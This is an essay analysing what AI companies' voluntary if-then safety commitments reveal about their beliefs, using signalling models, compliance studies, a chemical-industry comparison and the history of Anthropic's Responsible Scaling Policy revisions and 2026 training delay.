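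A company that simply didn't want to pause would move its trigger in the same way, but it and Fay should differ in the safeguards they offer next. The conditional risk at Fay's new trigger is 20%, twice the risk at the old one, so she should be willing to pay twice as much for the same safeguard against the same possible loss. In the decision model, the most she would pay rises from 50 to 100. If someone moves a trigger to a more dangerous capability and then offers the same safeguards as before, or weaker ones, new evidence about the old capability doesn't explain the change.

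Supporters of the retroactive approach add that developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. Fay could accept this and still move her trigger if she were nearly certain that the weak AI couldn't escape. But if she thought there was a 10% chance that it could, the conditional risk would still be 2%, and the safeguard would be worth 10 to her. She should then keep the old trigger if the safeguard costs less than 10.

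Authors can make it harder to move a trigger unnoticed by tying it to a fixed baseline. For automated AI research, Karnofsky suggested looking for a dramatic acceleration compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024. Those years are over, so the baseline can't rise along with the technology. If a trigger instead required progress to be twice as fast as in the previous year, AI progress could speed up by 50% every year, and be more than seven times as fast after five years, without ever reaching it.

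## Do companies adopt if-then commitments for strategic reasons?

Companies can gain from adopting an if-then commitment whether or not they believe in the danger it describes, so adoption alone is weak evidence of what they believe. A commitment is better evidence when the company has to give something up for it, and better still when an insincere company would have to give up more than a sincere one.

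### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can still learn from cheap talk depends on how far apart the speaker's and listener's interests are.

Suppose a regulator wants to match the strictness of its rules to the danger of a company's new model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the company knows the danger, and it always wants rules 0.1 looser than the regulator does. If the regulator believed precise figures, the company would understate the danger every time. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, every level of danger is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one it wants. The company can then credibly report only whether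 the danger is above or below 0.7. If the rules the two sides want differ by 0.25 or more, the regulator can't learn anything from what the company says.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a cost can make a claim believable. Suppose a degree costs able workers 5 in effort and other workers 15, and employers pay graduates 10 more. Only the able workers will study, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if the course taught them nothing. If employers paid graduates 20 more, the reward would exceed even the higher cost, so everyone would study and a degree would no longer distinguish anybody, which is called pooling.

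### Which companies would sign?

A published framework falls somewhere between cheap talk and a costly signal. A company can write one for very little, but may pay for breaking it in bad publicity, lost staff or tighter regulation. Let b be what the company gains today by signing, and let q be the chance that one of its models reaches the trigger, as before. If a model does, the company can keep its promise at a cost of c, or break it and pay R, the cost of being seen to break it. A company that cares only about its own gain will choose whichever is cheaper, so it signs if

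b > q × min(c, R),

where min(c, R) is the smaller of the two costs.

Suppose a company gains 2 from signing and would lose 100 by keeping the promise. Three invented companies differ in how likely they think the trigger is and how much they would lose by breaking the promise.

| Company | q | R | Expected cost of signing | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gable | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Holt | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Yes |
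| Ives | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |

Holt signs because it doubts that it will ever have to act on the commitment. Ives and Gable think the trigger is equally likely, but Ives plans to break its commitment, perhaps because few people would notice or mind. A reader who sees only the signatures can't tell which company doubts it will have to act and which plans to break its word.

Gable thinks the trigger is 50 times as likely as Holt does, but it refuses to sign because it couldn't easily get out of the promise. The reader may therefore also mistake Gable for the least worried of the three.

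A fourth company, Juno, has the same q and R as Gable but values safety for its own sake. Like B in the decision model, it thinks the safeguards would be worth 250 at the trigger, so it would pay 100 for them even without a promise. Signing adds nothing to its costs, so it signs too.

A harsher penalty would expose Ives but not Holt. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 100, Ives would expect to lose 50 and would refuse to sign, while Holt would still sign. A bigger reward would make signatures less informative. If governments and customers made signing worth 60, Gable would sign too, and all four companies would look the same.

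### What companies gain by signing

Regulation gives companies an obvious motive to adopt if-then commitments. A company with a published framework can argue that it doesn't need a law, or can try to shape the law that comes. Williams and Freund (2026) note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Karnofsky had hoped for something like this when he promoted if-then commitments in 2023. He wanted companies' voluntary practices to become a minimum for regulation if politicians were willing to act, and thought they might be the best available if politicians were not. He has since observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. A company that wanted weak laws could therefore keep its own practices modest.

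Companies may also adopt if-then commitments to impress potential employees and customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Businesses that build products on a model could inherit legal and operational risks from its developer, so they have a reason to prefer developers that seem careful. These incentives are plausible, but they don't show that any particular company acted on them.

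A company might also adopt if-then commitments to encourage its rivals to strengthen their safeguards. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic now promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. A company could want its rivals to be more careful because it fears AI, or only because the safeguards would add to their costs, so this motive doesn't reveal much about its beliefs either.

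Finally, managers may want a public promise because it helps them get things done inside the company. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function. He argues that the promise doesn't have to be ironclad to have this effect, since staff will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard their employer has publicly linked to safety.

### Did Anthropic's policy change what its staff did?

Karnofsky's best evidence concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy required strong protection against them once the company could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons, which happened in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved its present level of protection without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the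 model answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who would be exempt, and check that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy made clear that the company's leaders wanted the protection, and gave one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of tracking decisions across departments.

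Karnofsky is not neutral, since he has worked on the policy at Anthropic and has a financial interest in the company. There is also no otherwise identical Anthropic without the policy to compare against. However, he is open about the policy's disappointments. He isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and he thinks the security requirements may have drawn attention away from dull but useful improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard required stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model.

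If his account is right, Anthropic bore a real part of c, which Ives would never have done. That is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply bluffing about this safeguard. It is weaker evidence about the far more expensive promise to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026.

Karnofsky thinks a commitment will probably have little or no effect on a company that adopts it only to look good, because the company will drop it once it clearly starts to bind. He also doubts that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August 2026 shows that a company may accept at least some delay. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, so R was probably unusually high.

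### Who published a framework after Seoul?

Under the commitments from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. The list of companies without a framework comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025.

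| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere, Nvidia |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM, Samsung |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR didn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

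Seven companies published their commitments within about two weeks of each other, around the deadline. It is very unlikely that all seven became worried about AI in the same fortnight, so the timing shows that they published when they did because of outside pressure. They may still have been sincere, since sincere companies meet deadlines too. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the deadline existed, which makes their decisions slightly more informative about their motives. Google DeepMind also published before the deadline existed, but only days before the Seoul summit.

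The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the promise on time, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Because the promise was voluntary and carried no penalty, companies could get good publicity in Seoul and decide later whether to do the work.

By METR's count, only eight of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting development. Those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI did not. A company that never promises to stop has a lower c than one that does, so weaker beliefs are enough for it to sign.

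Vague wording makes the commitments even easier for companies to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitment.

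### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

The most detailed study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

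The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the others. The members may have taken their promises more seriously, or the largest AI developers may have had more to publish.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, one of the two safeguards in Karnofsky's weapons example. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual scores it describes.) The researchers gave credit only for public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also mostly don't develop their own models. The low scores therefore mean that the public couldn't check whether companies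 had kept the promise, but they don't show that companies broke it.

High scores can mislead as well. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies like to advertise those anyway. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they didn't make models that produce either. To find out whether a promise changed anything, we would need to know what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report this themselves.

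A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For 64% of all material changes, including additions, the company's own explanation of the revision didn't identify both the commitment and how it had changed. For 30%, the explanation didn't even mention the right general topic.

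By the stricter standard, companies also failed to disclose a larger share of weakenings (70%) than of strengthenings (52%). OpenAI's first framework, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The original had covered models that matched or exceeded the best existing ones, while the new file covered only those that exceeded them.

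Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these explanations may just be more excited about what they added. AI models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person to check it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the pattern matters for the signalling model because R is what a company loses if it is *seen* to break a promise. If a company would lose 100 when someone notices a breach, but there is only a 3% chance that anyone does, its expected R is 3, the same as Ives's.

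### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried voluntary commitments long before AI companies did. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies had a terrible reputation. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on health, safety and the environment.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains why a whole industry might want such a programme. When one company has an accident, the public may blame all of them, so each benefits if the others behave better. But each would also like to leave the work to the others (free riding). The dirtiest companies may be especially keen to join because they have the most to gain from a better image (adverse selection). Companies may also make less effort after joining if outsiders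 can't see what they do (moral hazard).

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the environmental records of Responsible Care members with those of other chemical companies to test whether the programme overcame these problems. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The results were more consistent with critics' predictions of opportunism than with the theory that peer pressure and shared norms would improve members' behaviour even without penalties. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

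The comparison with non-members mattered because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anyone who looked only at members before and after they joined could have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that was happening anyway. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies, whose safeguards might have improved without any framework.

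By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He finds that successful programmes usually rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check whether members comply.

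We should be careful about applying this to AI. American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could measure whether members' behaviour had improved. Nobody has a comparable yearly measure of how much risk an AI company creates, so a company that is bluffing can more easily go unnoticed. However, there are far fewer frontier AI companies than chemical companies, and journalists and researchers watch them closely.

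### When the law requires a framework

Adoption has become even less informative now that some companies have no choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign it must give the AI Office a framework. Gable, Holt, Ives and Juno would all publish a framework if the law required it.

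Even the existence of a trigger may now reveal little about what a company believes. METR's comparison of the frameworks shows that the European code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company that was certain no model would ever reach that tier would still have to define it.

But the law can make the contents more informative. Under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The fine raises R, but probably not by much. If keeping a promise to delay a model would cost $100 million, a company that doesn't mind the bad publicity would rather pay $1 million.

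The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since they can't be fined for breaking a limit they never wrote down. xAI removed its published numerical limits at the end of June 2026, six months after the law took effect, though we don't know whether the law was the reason. A company that still publishes a precise limit is taking a legal risk it could easily have avoided, so the limit is better evidence of sincerity than it would have been in 2024.

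A promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may carry less legal risk than one in the separate documents both companies have for regulators. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security audit commitments from the policy to its compliance document without explaining the connection. Zhu groups such moves with weakened commitments, but a promise that a state can enforce may be harder to break than one that the public can only complain about.

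SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, and the European code requires a changelog. So far these duties haven't clearly made revisions easier to follow. By Zhu's stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 60% of the material changes in the three revisions they finished before 2026 and 67% in the five they finished afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. A company can still publish a long justification that leaves out half of what it changed. Zhu thinks regulators should require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

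### Making a promise costly to break

States face a similar problem when they promise not to use a future advantage against their rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI. One method is to set up a penalty for breaking the promise. Making the promise publicly does this if people remember it and are willing to punish a breach.

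AI companies can make their commitments more binding by making breaches easier to detect. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). If such evaluators raised the chance of detection from 3% to 90%, a breach that leads to a loss of 100 when noticed would have an expected loss of 90. Ives would then refuse to sign, because it would expect to lose 45 by doing so.

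Somebody also has to punish companies that break their commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a mathematical model of companies racing to dominate a market with AI. In the model, punishing every company that takes risks can lead to bad outcomes because it sometimes amounts to over-regulation. The results are better if companies can choose whether to make a binding safety agreement, and their peers or an institution punish only those that break it. The model covers only simplified companies in a short race, but its result agrees with what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry.

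Reputation may still not be enough to hold a company to its promise once the stakes rise, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. For example, a company that expects to lose 100 by keeping its promise and 150 by breaking it is sincere when it says it will comply. But if its model becomes so valuable that holding it back would mean losing 1,000, the company will break the promise and accept the loss of 150. Its customers and shareholders might even be pleased. Leaders can also change their minds or lose their jobs, so a promise that was believable from one chief executive may not be from the next.

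A company can make an if-then commitment more credible by paying some of the cost in advance. The signal from money already spent can't weaken later, although a rich company might spend it just for the publicity. Spending reveals the most about a company's intentions when it is worth more to a company that means to keep its promise. International relations scholars call such spending a reducible cost, because the company recovers part of the money by following through.

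Suppose a company can spend 40 on safeguards today to cut the cost of complying at the trigger from 100 to 60. Juno thinks there is a 50% chance that it will need them, so it expects to save 20 later, which makes the net cost of the early work 20. Holt expects to save only 0.4 because it doubts that the trigger will ever come. Ives saves nothing because it never intended to comply. If customers and regulators reward early preparation with a benefit worth 30, Juno will build the safeguards now, and Holt and Ives will not.

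## What did Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment show about its beliefs?

By removing its pause commitment in February 2026, Anthropic showed that it didn't think the world would be safer if it stopped alone. Many readers of the old policy had believed it did, partly because people at Anthropic had encouraged them to. The removal showed much less about how dangerous Anthropic thought its models were, since people who supported the change gave quite different reasons for it.

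### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until its security could probably keep out criminals and terrorists. More generally, it wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to plan its finances so it could afford a pause.

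Anthropic left itself very little room to continue just because a competitor had. It said it might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. In a footnote, it added that other companies having dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

METR suggested a much wider escape clause in its own proposal that month. If a developer thought its competitors' scaling posed an unacceptable risk, and had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", it could in some cases continue scaling. It would have to campaign intensively for regulation and admit that its own systems posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. But a careless competitor would be enough to justify using the clause, even if no rogue state was involved. Anthropic therefore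 appeared more willing to stop alone than METR thought a company had to be.

Anthropic encouraged that conclusion. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, the company said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the success story he sketched, AI companies would stop scaling when their models reached set capabilities and resume only after meeting specific safety targets. Another early commentary, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as another name for them.

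By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on competitors, though only in another footnote. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which was almost exactly the argument it had rejected in 2023. If it did lower its safeguards, it would still have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

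The main text of version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to pause training if its security wasn't ready, and to delete a model's weights if lesser measures failed. The policy's first sentence still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A careful reader could have inferred from the new footnote that the company's beliefs had changed, but far more people read a document's first sentence than its footnotes.

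### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), one column of a table lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic withdrew its old commitment to pause, writing that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally".

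For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's recommendations to developers go much further than its own promises. If a model could help a team of experts make biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it so well that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises only protections that are at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more kinds of request, plus advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. A shortfall like this would have led to a pause under the old policy, but now Anthropic has to describe it in public instead.

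Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it defends going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those competitors and report what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the report. These rules keep much of the honesty METR wanted from a company using the escape clause, but the company no longer has to exhaust its other options first.

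Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. (It set one goal in February with "moderate confidence" and completed it in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.)

Anthropic retained two promises to delay, which appear in an appendix about competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic describes the first two cases below, and the other two follow from them.

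| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none of them will soon develop a highly capable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
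| At least one of them has such a model, or soon will, and can't make that argument | No |
| It can't tell | Only if its best judgement is that one of the first two cases applies |

When Anthropic is uncertain, its policy now tends to let it go ahead. Under version 2.2, it had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold. Under the appendix of commitments about competitors, it has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and it admits that it will often lack this information. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, still has such an appendix.

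Anthropic may give up very little by making these promises. If it thinks the first two cases will hardly ever arise, it is like Holt, the invented company that signed because it doubted it would ever have to act. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks this part of the policy has little upside or downside and describes it as a way to signal intentions.

The appendix is still evidence of Anthropic's beliefs. A company that thought its most capable models posed almost no risk would have no safety reason to hold them back while it was ahead. Anthropic says it would hold its own models back if doing so wouldn't just let a less careful company overtake it. The old commitment to pause didn't show that the possibility of being overtaken mattered so much to Anthropic.

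### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade others to act. If one of its models became able to help produce biological weapons from start to finish, Anthropic would add safeguards and show its evidence to governments and competitors. It had expected that it would be difficult or impossible to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It had hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help.

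Anthropic gave three reasons why this plan was failing. First, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

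Anthropic could have solved the last problem by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It chose not to, because that would have undermined the point of the policy. This is some evidence of candour, since a company that only wanted to look good might well have chosen the easier definitions, which would have drawn less attention.

Karnofsky's reasons overlap with these, but he doesn't describe a plan that failed because politics changed. He says he never saw a pause by one company as a core goal of these policies, and that getting careful companies to slow down while others didn't was never part of his model.

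Karnofsky also says Anthropic couldn't have met the highest requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then probably have required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that so quickly without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting it enough to have a similar effect. He might support such a slowdown if everyone else did the same, but he doesn't think they would.

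Karnofsky also describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections against novices making weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's escape clause was based on the assumption that a company would know when its models became dangerous and could use that knowledge to alarm governments. Karnofsky now thinks this assumption was a mistake. He expects that if Anthropic paused in the grey zone, it would look deluded and alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

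He mainly wanted the revision to correct design flaws in the policy. One flaw, he felt, was that the threat of a pause put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. He denies that a new disappointment with politics prompted the revision, because he thinks it had been clear for some time that strong regulation wasn't coming.

The decision model shows why the two explanations imply different beliefs. Suppose a highly capable model brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and pausing means a loss of 50. If every developer paused, the risk would halve, reducing the expected loss by 100. If only one developer paused, the risk would fall by a twentieth, reducing the expected loss by 10. Pausing would therefore make sense if every developer did it, but not if only one did.

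In 2023, someone might have thought there was a 60% chance that the other developers would join a pause. A promise to pause would then have been worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 on average, which is more than 50. By 2026, the same person might have put that chance at 10%. The promise would then be worth 19, so it would make sense to withdraw it, even though the person's estimate of the danger had stayed at 20%.

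Anthropic's official explanation fits someone like this. So does a comment by Sam Bowman, who works there, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky is more like someone who never counted on the 60% and would have made the promise depend on other developers from the start. Both supported the revision, so removing a commitment can be just as ambiguous as recommending a pause.

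A less flattering explanation is that a promise to pause is easy to make while the trigger seems far away and harder to keep as the trigger gets closer. If Holt came to think its chance of reaching the trigger was 50% instead of 1%, its expected loss from keeping the promise would rise from 1 to 50, and it would want to get out. Anthropic withdrew its commitment when its leaders thought the next thresholds might be two years away or less. Karnofsky says he would rather revise the policy early and on principle than at the last possible moment, which seems reasonable. But a company that had never meant to pause would also prefer to withdraw before it reached the trigger, so we can't tell from the timing whether Anthropic had meant to pause.

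### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued on 1 April 2026 that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it reached the thresholds instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release. His advice to anyone making such promises was, "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that."

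Mowshowitz knew about the footnote on competitors in the earlier version. He objected that Anthropic had presented the footnote as something for emergencies, and was now saying it would hold back only if all the other relevant companies did. He also pointed out that Anthropic might now reach a dangerous threshold first, in which case it couldn't claim to be adding only a little to a risk others had already created.

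Even the critics didn't generally want Anthropic to keep the old policy just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Karnofsky about if-then commitments, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should be held accountable for making the promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the 2023 commitment. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

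Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He was less sure about the other charges and thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example. But he conceded that the 2023 text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

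Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He adds that the company always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. I find the critics more persuasive, because a warning in a footnote does little to inform readers when several employees have assured them of the opposite.

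### What readers could have inferred from the old text

The 2023 policy was consistent with at least three beliefs. Anthropic might have thought that it should stop even if nobody else did. It might have expected other developers or governments to join in by the time it mattered. Or it might have doubted that it would ever have to stop, and expected to rewrite the policy if it did. Many readers assumed the first, but Anthropic's 2026 account supports the second, at least for the highest safety levels.

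Karnofsky's beliefs don't show what the original authors thought, because he wasn't working at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0. The text probably didn't rest on a single belief either. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Thomas says he had thought for a while that a pause by Anthropic alone was relatively unlikely. Both could support the same policy without settling how likely a pause was.

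The published text can also lag well behind what people inside a company think. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and Karnofsky started pushing for it the next month. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that March and May, and both kept the commitment to pause. So for about a year, outsiders read a promise that the person leading its revision thought was a bad idea. They could have learned more by asking him whether Anthropic should pause if its competitors wouldn't.

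Anthropic disclosed much of its thinking about cooperation when it gave up its pause commitment. It expected some competitors to carry on, thought a lone pause could let the least careful companies set the pace, and said it might wait if it were well ahead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models. The policy had never contained a forecast of when models would cross the next thresholds, but Karnofsky gave a rough one.

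The removal showed less about how large Anthropic thought the danger was. Karnofsky said he didn't think the catastrophic risk from the models of early 2026 was high, but someone who thought it was 10 times higher could have reached the same conclusion about pausing alone. In the example above, if a lone pause removes only a twentieth of the risk and costs 50, it isn't worth doing even if catastrophe is certain. A company's refusal to pause alone is therefore very weak evidence that it thinks its models are safe.

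### A delay without a published trigger

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

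So nine months after Anthropic said it couldn't promise to pause alone, it was pausing part of its work alone. The two are consistent, because Karnofsky had written that pausing alone might sometimes be right, and that he had a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. He didn't think anyone could describe those circumstances well enough in advance to make a good commitment.

The delay doesn't seem to come from the appendix on competitors either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first promise requires.

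We can still learn something from the delay, because Anthropic gave up time to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. He evidently thought that better security and alignment for the next model were worth at least that long a delay. He also called a general pause in AI development undesirable, so there are sacrifices he wouldn't make for more time. These two answers put rough limits on what he would give up for safety, much as the two prices did for C in the decision model.

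Without a published trigger, however, readers can't tell what would have made the delay unnecessary. Anthropic may have decided that its existing security made the next model too dangerous to train, or that thieves would want it more than earlier ones. It may also have been ready to pause for other reasons. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, and they may be able to check.

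He also had a political reason to act. In the same essay he proposed principles for a law on frontier AI, and he described Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The delay was therefore partly a way to persuade lawmakers. Even if it was sincere, it might have been shorter, or not have happened at all, if he hadn't also been addressing Congress.

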